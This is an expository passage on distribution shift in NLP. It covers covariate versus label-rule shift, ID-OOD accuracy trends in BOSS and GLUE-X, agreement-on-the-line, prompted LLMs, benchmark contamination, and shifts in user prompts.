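Similarity, length and size of drop all describe how far apart two datasets are. It may matter more what kind of change separates them. For a text x and a label y, the probability of seeing both together is

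p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

where p(x) describes which texts occur and p(y | x) describes which label a given text gets. In an input shift, p(x) changes and the labelling rule p(y | x) stays the same. Researchers also call this covariate shift. In a label-rule shift, or concept shift, the same text gets a different label.

*Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the n-word as an example of a label-rule shift in toxicity detection. The word is abusive from some speakers and ordinary among others, so the right label can change while the text stays the same. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives HANS, the test set for word-overlap shortcuts, as an example of an input shift. Its sentences are unusual, but what counts as entailment stays the same.

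The two kinds of shift should produce different patterns. Take a task with two labels, and suppose that the OOD annotators would label a share d of the texts differently from the ID annotators. If a model follows the ID rule correctly on a share a of the texts, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the disagreements, then

OOD accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d = d + (1 − 2d) × a

OOD accuracy is then a linear function of ID accuracy, with slope 1 − 2d. With d = 0.2, the slope is 0.6, so a model with 90% ID accuracy gets 74% on the OOD data, and one with perfect ID accuracy gets 80%. This line looks just like the shallow linear patterns in BOSS, so a linear pattern doesn't show that the two datasets share a labelling rule.

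An input shift can instead change how reliable a shortcut is. Suppose that a cue gives the right answer on 80% of the ID examples, and that models first guess, then follow the cue, then learn to read the text with 90% accuracy. The ID and OOD accuracies at each stage depend on how often the cue is right in the OOD data:

| Cue is right in the OOD data | Guessing (ID, OOD) | Following the cue (ID, OOD) | Reading the text (ID, OOD) | Pattern |
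|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50, 50 | 80, 80 | 90, 90 | linear |
| 65% | 50, 50 | 80, 65 | 90, 90 | slightly bent |
| 50% | 50, 50 | 80, 50 | 90, 90 | sharply bent |
| 20% | 50, 50 | 80, 20 | 90, 90 | V-shaped |

If training stops while the models still follow the cue, the third row gives a flat pattern and the last row gives a negative one. Varying only how reliable the training cue is in the OOD data can therefore produce nearly every pattern in BOSS. The example assumes that models learn the cue first. The results of Tu and colleagues support this assumption for NLI, but nobody has shown it for all five tasks.

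SimCSE similarity would miss a change in the cue's reliability, which may be what happened with WANLI.

The reliability of a known cue is easy to measure. Researchers could calculate the share of MNLI examples with high word overlap between premise and hypothesis that are labelled entailment, then do the same for ANLI, ContractNLI and WANLI. The distractor explanation for the V requires this share to be much lower in the OOD datasets. But a model may also rely on cues that nobody has thought of, which are harder to check.

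*Hidden Covariate Shift* (2019) controls the cue directly by mixing two collections of Amazon reviews so that 80% of the training reviews from one collection are positive, compared with 20% of those from the other. Half the test reviews from each collection are positive. A model that recognises only the collection would score 80% on ID data and 50% on OOD data, as in the third row of the table. The paper calls this concept drift, because the link between collection and label changes, but a reader who judged each review by its text would give the same labels in both datasets. Changing the test proportions in steps from 80/20 to 20/80, while keeping the task, training data and metric fixed, would show whether the pattern changes from a line to a bend to a V.

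Telling the two kinds of shift apart in existing data is harder. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) introduces SHIFT, a statistical test for whether one kind of shift lowers accuracy by more than 5% in a subgroup of at least 5% of the examples. In one case study, a BERT-based classifier was 1.3% less accurate on Civil Comments examples that mention women than on the rest. The test gave a p-value of 0.00 for an input shift and 0.83 for a label-rule shift. Comments in the affected subgroup more often discussed politics, society, race and identity.

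This is a weak test of what happens between datasets. Both groups of comments come from the same platform and annotation project, so there was little reason to expect different labelling rules. The method would be more informative on Civil Comments and Implicit Hate, whose annotators had different instructions.

The two kinds of shift need different remedies. Better training can in principle teach a model to ignore a misleading cue. For a label-rule shift, the developer needs labels that follow the new rule. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the rule, because the learner never sees them.

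### Checking for a line without labels

Researchers can sometimes find out whether a line holds without any OOD labels, by measuring how often two models give the same answer. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, the researchers plotted each pair of models' agreement on ID data against the pair's agreement on OOD data, using probit axes. They found three regularities in neural networks:

- When ID and OOD accuracy have a strong linear relationship, so do ID and OOD agreement.
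- The two lines then have nearly the same slope and intercept.
- When the accuracy line is weak, the agreement line is weak too.

For FMoW satellite images, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. For Camelyon17 tissue images, R² was only 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement.

A developer can use the agreement line to predict OOD accuracy. Suppose that one pair of models agrees on 80% of the ID examples and 65% of the OOD examples, and another pair on 90% and 77%. On the probit scale, the line through these two points is

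probit(OOD) = 0.80 × probit(ID) − 0.29

For a model with 85% ID accuracy, this predicts an OOD accuracy of about 71%. A real estimate would use many pairs, and a refined version of the method also uses the model's agreement with the others.

The 2022 study included one language task, the shift from SQuAD to questions about Amazon reviews. F1 requires a correct answer, so for each pair of models the researchers scored each model's answers as if the other's were correct, then averaged the two scores. For 99 models, the agreement line had an R² of 0.94, and the predicted F1 scores were off by 2.8 points on average. This was an easy case, since Miller, Krauth and colleagues had already shown that the F1 scores themselves follow a line.

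*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) seems to be the most recent direct test on language models. It covers 450 fine-tuning runs of two small models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M. Agreement between runs tracked accuracy when the runs started with different random values in the last layer. When the runs differed only in the order of the training data or in which subset they saw, they agreed too often on the OOD data, and the predictions of OOD performance were worse. For the shift from SQuAD to Amazon, the average error was 6% of the true score with different random last layers, 10% with different orders and 16% with different subsets.

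Combining eleven pretrained models, from OPT-125M to Llama 2, gave errors of 3.6% for the shift from SQuAD to Amazon and 2.9% for the shift from MNLI to SNLI. All eleven lay on the same accuracy line, despite being pretrained on different mixtures of text. In image classification, different pretraining data often puts models on different lines.

Both studies tested language models on mild shifts, and agreement could easily mislead on the BOSS pairs. Two models that follow the cue in the last row of the table above always give the same answer, both ID and OOD, while their accuracy falls from 80% to 20%. Two models that read the text and make independent errors agree on 82% of the examples in both datasets. Pairs of the same kind therefore lie on the diagonal. A mixed pair would reveal the problem, because its agreement falls from 74% ID to 26% OOD. If all the models followed the cue, though,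 agreement would suggest no loss of accuracy. Real models wouldn't share a cue so exactly, but the runs that differed only in data order failed in the same direction.

Agreement also can't detect a label-rule shift. It doesn't use labels, so relabelling the OOD data by a different rule would leave every agreement score unchanged.

Newer models may share more of their errors. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), excess agreement between two models rose from +0.056 for 2024 models to +0.178 for 2026 models. Agreement with human readers rose at a similar rate but remained far lower. The study didn't test robustness, but its results are a reason not to treat agreement between recent models as evidence that they are right.

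Agreement may still be good enough for ranking. One theory of why agreement should track accuracy requires calibration, meaning that models' confidence matches how often they are right. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that calibration broke down on two shifted image datasets, but the rank correlation between agreement-based predictions and accuracy was 0.979 on one and 0.926 on the other.

On hard text shifts, a small labelled sample would be safer. With 200 labelled OOD examples and a model near 33% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 6.5 points. Scoring a range of models on those examples would probably reveal a fall of about 13 points, like the one on WANLI, but could miss the 5-point fall on ANLI.

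## Large language models that are prompted instead of fine-tuned

The patterns described so far come from models trained on one labelled dataset. A large language model can also do these tasks by following a written instruction, such as to classify a review as positive, negative or neutral, without any change to its parameters. Zero-shot prompting gives the model only the instruction and the text, while in-context learning adds a few labelled examples to the prompt.

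A prompted model has no single training set, so the horizontal axis of the ID-OOD plot changes meaning. If researchers plot such a model's accuracy on tweets against its accuracy on Amazon reviews, "ID" refers only to the dataset on which they fine-tuned the smaller models. The prompted model learned from a huge mixture of text that probably included both reviews and tweets. Yuan and colleagues say it is unclear which of their datasets are out-of-distribution for such models, and that the only certain shift is to data published after the model's training data ends.

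*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns that a model can look robust just because a benchmark resembles the model's pretraining data. It also treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution, which matters below because some models fail because they don't write their answers in the expected format.

### The 2023 tests in BOSS

Yuan and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, and Meta's LLaMA-7B. Newer models now outperform all three, but these results are still the most direct comparison of fine-tuned and prompted models on the BOSS pairs. The table shows zero-shot scores next to those of the ordinary fine-tuned models.

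| Task | Dataset | Fine-tuned | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon (ID) | 90.94 | 82.92 | 85.63 |
| | DynaSent | 47.38 | 70.09 | 74.46 |
| | SemEval | 49.90 | 66.86 | 68.33 |
| | SST | 75.16 | 77.13 | 77.04 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments (ID) | 87.15 | 74.20 | 76.10 |
| | AdvCivil | 57.47 | 69.14 | 80.57 |
| | Implicit Hate | 63.77 | 60.56 | 52.69 |
| | ToxiGen | 68.83 | 69.04 | 72.76 |
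| NLI | MNLI (ID) | 89.40 | 69.74 | 68.78 |
| | ANLI | 36.19 | 48.44 | 46.84 |
| | ContractNLI | 37.06 | 37.40 | 50.82 |
| | WANLI | 63.32 | 52.24 | 48.95 |
| NER | Few-NERD (ID) | 79.89 | 38.96 | 36.53 |
| | CoNLL | 69.10 | 47.03 | 51.36 |
| | E-NER | 48.01 | 35.52 | 30.29 |
| | WNUT | 45.45 | 32.54 | 33.35 |
| Question answering | SQuAD (ID) | 93.14 | 83.68 | 81.21 |
| | AdvQA | 51.19 | 55.50 | 50.49 |
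| | NewsQA | 63.77 | 54.78 | 47.68 |
| | SearchQA | 37.47 | 63.74 | 64.38 |

The tuned models outperform both prompted models on all five ID datasets. On the fifteen OOD datasets, text-davinci-003 outperforms the tuned models on nine and gpt-3.5-turbo on eight. The gpt-3.5-turbo result on ContractNLI is doubtful, because its score of 50.82% doesn't correspond to any whole number of correct answers out of 2,091. The model probably answered only some of the examples, perhaps those with contracts short enough for its input limit.

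### Above the trend for several reasons

Many prompted models lie above the trend for fine-tuned models. In sentiment analysis, text-davinci-003 scored 83% on Amazon and 70% on DynaSent. Among fine-tuned models, DynaSent accuracy rises with Amazon accuracy, so one with 83% on Amazon should score below the 47% that T5 reached on DynaSent after fine-tuning. That puts text-davinci-003 at least 23 points above the trend. On ANLI, text-davinci-003 scored 48%, while no fine-tuned model in the BOSS plot scored much above 38%, whatever its MNLI score.

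Effective robustness is a valid comparison only when all the models share an ID dataset, so this apparent large gain may be misleading. A model can also lie above the line because its ID score is low. In NER, text-davinci-003 has an F1 of 39 on Few-NERD, for which the approximate DeBERTa lines predict 34 on CoNLL, 23 on E-NER and 22 on WNUT. It scored 47, 36 and 33, all well above the lines but worse than the fully trained DeBERTa. Its Few-NERD score is probably low because the dataset has eight entity types with their own annotation rules, which DeBERTa learned from 130,000 sentences and the prompted model had to guess. Its higher score on CoNLL, which has only four types, fits this explanation.

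The same reasoning may explain part of the gap in sentiment, though not by moving the point to the left, since no tuned model scored near 70% on DynaSent. BOSS's neutral Amazon examples are three-star reviews, which often praise one thing and criticise another. Neutral tweets are more likely to express no opinion. T5 learned the Amazon meaning of "neutral", while a prompted model has to rely on the word's ordinary meaning. If so, prompting avoids a label-rule shift that fine-tuning introduces. Counting how many of T5's errors involve the neutral label would test this.

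In question answering, SearchQA is the hardest of the three OOD datasets for the tuned T5 and the easiest for all three large language models, including LLaMA-7B. Its questions come from an archive of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, so a model trained on much of the web may know the answers without reading the passage. Answering from memory isn't evidence that the model reads unfamiliar text well. Asking the questions without the passages would show how much memory contributes to the scores.

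Model size accounts for most of the gap on ANLI, where T5-3B, fully fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 45.97, only 2.5 points below text-davinci-003. Size doesn't account for the gaps on DynaSent and SearchQA, where T5-3B scored 51.11 and 34.75, far behind the prompted models.

The high score on AdvCivil probably has more to do with gpt-3.5-turbo's tendency to flag comments as toxic. With the label shares estimated earlier, a model that catches 82% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 25% of benign ones would score 76% on Civil Comments and 81% on AdvCivil, which match gpt-3.5-turbo's scores. The model could behave the same way on both datasets and still score higher on AdvCivil, where a larger share of comments are toxic.

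The prompted models may also form a trend of their own. On MNLI and ANLI, the zero-shot scores of LLaMA-7B (32.81 and 26.83), T0-3B (44.50 and 35.00), gpt-3.5-turbo and text-davinci-003 lie within one point of a rising line with a slope of about 0.56. They show no sign of the V that the tuned models produce. However, four models are too few to establish a shape, and T5-3B without fine-tuning, which was close to guessing on both datasets, lies about 5 points above the line. Plotting a few dozen prompted models this way would take little work, and new prompted models should be compared with the line fitted to those.

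### Where examples in the prompt helped

Yuan and colleagues also put examples from the ID dataset into the prompts. This raised text-davinci-003's score on 18 of the 20 datasets, LLaMA-7B's on 15 and gpt-3.5-turbo's on 13. LLaMA-7B's four gains in NER are meaningless, because its F1 stayed below 1 with or without examples, probably because it couldn't produce the required format. T5-3B gained nothing in classification, and its F1 on SQuAD fell from 46.64 to 35.50.

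Adding examples from the ID datasets to the prompt improved text-davinci-003 by an average of 3.1 points on the five ID datasets and 4.9 points on the fifteen OOD datasets. The largest gains were 18 points on ContractNLI and about 10 on each NER dataset, where the answer format is hardest to explain in words. The examples therefore seem to show the model what an answer should look like and teach it little about Amazon reviews or Wikipedia sentences.

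Prompt examples from the test dataset's own training data had no great advantage over examples from the ID dataset. Yuan and colleagues could compare the two on ten OOD datasets for text-davinci-003, and the ID examples worked better on seven. Question answering was the main exception. For gpt-3.5-turbo, NewsQA examples raised the NewsQA score from 50.37 to 56.63. They suggest that examples from the same dataset make the expected question style and text length clearer.

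Examples in the prompt can also reduce accuracy. They lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy on Civil Comments from 76% to 60% and left its AdvCivil score unchanged. A prompted model's position on the plot therefore depends on the prompt, so a fair plot would show several prompts per model.

### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in GLUE-X

Yang and colleagues tested the same two OpenAI models, which they call GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on 1,000 examples per task. The prompts contained one ID example for each label.

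| | Average ID score | Average OOD score | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the ID score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 76.49 | 64.98 | 11.5 | 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.39 | 66.90 | 11.5 | 14.7% |
| ELECTRA-large, fine-tuned | 89.18 | 74.62 | 14.6 | 16.3% |
| Human annotators | 87.10 | 80.14 | 7.0 | 8.0% |

The table in GLUE-X makes the prompted models look more robust than they are, because it lists their loss in points (11.5) beside a percentage loss for ELECTRA-large (21.87%). That percentage is also wrong. It is based on an OOD average of 69.68, apparently a typo, since the eight scores in that row average 74.68. Yang and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as slightly behind ELECTRA-large on the OOD data, but it is nearly 8 points behind. The prompted models lose only a slightly smaller share of their ID score than the best fine-tuned model does.

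They do lie about 6 points above the line through the nineteen tuned models, which predicts 58.6 for GPT-3 and 60.9 for GPT-3.5. But both have lower ID averages than any of the nineteen, so this extends the line beyond its data. The advantage also varies by task:

- On CoLA (grammatical acceptability), GPT-3.5 scores 54.99 ID and 30.77 OOD. DistilBERT has almost the same ID score, 54.43, and an OOD score of only 12.37.
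- On STS-B (sentence similarity), GPT-3 scores 88.10 ID and 73.74 OOD, while ELECTRA-large scores 88.06 and 81.14. Here the prompted model is the less robust one.
- On RTE (entailment), GPT-3.5 scores 82.71 ID and 66.15 OOD. Two tuned models with ID scores of 83.39, T5-base and BART-large, get 73.85 and 71.94.

CoLA alone accounts for more than 2 of the 6 points. Its OOD dataset, Grammar Test, comes from public websites that may well have been in GPT-3.5's pretraining data. Yang and colleagues warn that the results are only for reference, since they don't know whether the models' training data included the GLUE-X datasets.

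### How much contamination could explain

Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Suppose that a model remembers the answers to a share m of the test questions and has accuracy a on the rest:

score = m + (1 − m) × a

If text-davinci-003 without contamination were no better on DynaSent than the tuned T5, which has 47% accuracy, it would need to have memorized 43% of the answers to reach 70%. On ANLI, it would need to have memorized 19% of the answers to explain its lead over T5, but only 5% to explain its lead over T5-3B. Contamination is therefore an implausible explanation for the whole DynaSent result, but a plausible one for the remaining lead over T5-3B on ANLI.

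Contaminated ID data would instead move a model to the right on the plot and make it look less robust. This could happen with SQuAD and MNLI, which are popular enough to appear in many places on the web.

Deliberate contamination can raise benchmark scores a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies each of six whole benchmarks. The contaminated copy averaged 53.27% on those benchmarks, and the clean copy averaged 42.47%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave a higher average than either, 61.18%.

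Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, asked whether contamination changes which models come out ahead. They used recorded answers from 47 public models to 3,691 questions from four benchmarks, each asked in its original wording and in a paraphrase. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. They first tested the method on Llama-2 models that other researchers had trained on the test questions. For those models, the originals were about 19 points easier than the paraphrases, after subtracting the gap for a clean model. For models trained only on the legitimate training data, the difference was about −1 point.

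Among the public models, the median effect was zero, and 95% of the cases were below 3.5 points. Model rankings on the original and paraphrased questions had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 means identical rankings, and no model moved more than three places. In a simulation that gave half the models an unfair advantage, the correlation fell below 0.97 only when the advantage reached about 16 points.

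The method has limits that matter for the BOSS results. Subtracting the clean model's gap hides any inflation that the clean model shares, so most of the evidence that contamination raises scores comes from the deliberately contaminated models. Paraphrasing a question also can't show whether a model has learned the fact behind it, as may happen with SearchQA. Xiao and Cheng partly address this by also using newly written questions, on which the correlation was still 0.972. The public models come from families that are now old, such as Llama-3 and Qwen1.5. Also, a correlation over 47 models of very different ability will be high even if the top five change order.

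### Old benchmarks against rewritten ones

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the BOSS plots with a large set of current prompted models, and the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* still cites BOSS for the linear, bent and V-shaped patterns. The closest recent evidence comes from comparing scores on published benchmarks with scores on rewritten or regenerated versions of them. These comparisons are like ID-OOD plots with a mild shift, similar to the one for the new SQuAD questions about Wikipedia. Models that score higher on the original benchmark usually score higher on the new version too.

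*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing benchmark questions changed models' accuracies but largely preserved their ranking. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical constructions, found nearly equal scores on original and reworded problems. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 4.0 ± 3.6 points lower on the reworded problems, but this drop is no longer significant after correcting for the twelve models tested.

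Models' scores on old and new test questions agree more closely when averaged than when compared one subject or capability at a time. *YourBench* (2025) generated new questions for seven subjects of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and tested eight models on the old and new questions. Across the 56 pairs of model and subject, the correlation between old and new accuracy was only 0.38, but ranking the models by their average score over the subjects gave the same order on both sets of questions. *MMBench-Live* (2026) also reports closer agreement between model averages than between scores on single capabilities, for models that also process images.

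Noise explains some of this, but a low correlation across pairs can also arise when every subject has a perfectly rising trend. In this invented example, the new questions are 10 points harder in history and 40 points harder in law:

| Model | Subject | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | history | 50 | 40 |
| B | history | 60 | 50 |
| A | law | 70 | 30 |
| B | law | 80 | 40 |

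Model B beats model A by 10 points in every comparison, yet the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores across the four rows is −0.32. Pooling several tasks in one plot can therefore produce a weak or even negative trend that doesn't exist within any of the tasks. Each pair of datasets needs its own plot, as in BOSS.

There is little direct evidence from recent fine-tuned models. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) compares methods that fine-tune large language models by training a small set of added parameters. The models were tuned on OBQA, a set of science questions, and tested on six other question sets, on topics from science to law. The method with the best ID accuracy was also the best on five of the six. This is consistent with OOD accuracy rising with ID accuracy, but the comparison covers only a handful of methods and the differences are small, with a largest OOD gain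 of 1.5 points.

### Shifts in what users ask

For chat models, the distribution shift that matters most in practice may be in users' prompts. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with OpenAI models. They fine-tuned 81 versions of two Qwen2.5 models and Llama3-8B, each on prompts from one period, group of users or region, and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data from the same source as the test prompts, and judged which were better.

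| What changes | Similarity of the prompts (0 to 1) | Shifted model loses | Shifted model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Two random samples of WildChat have a similarity of 0.96, as measured by MAUVE. Similarity predicts the losses poorly, as it did in BOSS. Prompts from different user groups are slightly more alike than prompts from different periods, but losses are twice as frequent between user groups.

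The oracle's training data may explain the difference. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users of the model often reuse the same template. An oracle trained on such a group has probably seen near copies of the test prompts, even though no test prompt appears in its training data. In the comparison over time, the oracle trained on all months up to the test month, so its data was much less specialised. An 87% loss rate may therefore reflect the oracle's strength more than the shifted model's deterioration.

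These results don't give an ID-OOD trend either, because each loss rate compares two models on a single test, and a trend requires both an ID and an OOD score for each model. The 81 models could provide those scores if GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of one fixed opponent, both on prompts from the model's own source and on prompts from another source. With only three base models, though, the ID scores might span too narrow a range to show a bend, so the experiment would also need smaller models and shorter training runs.
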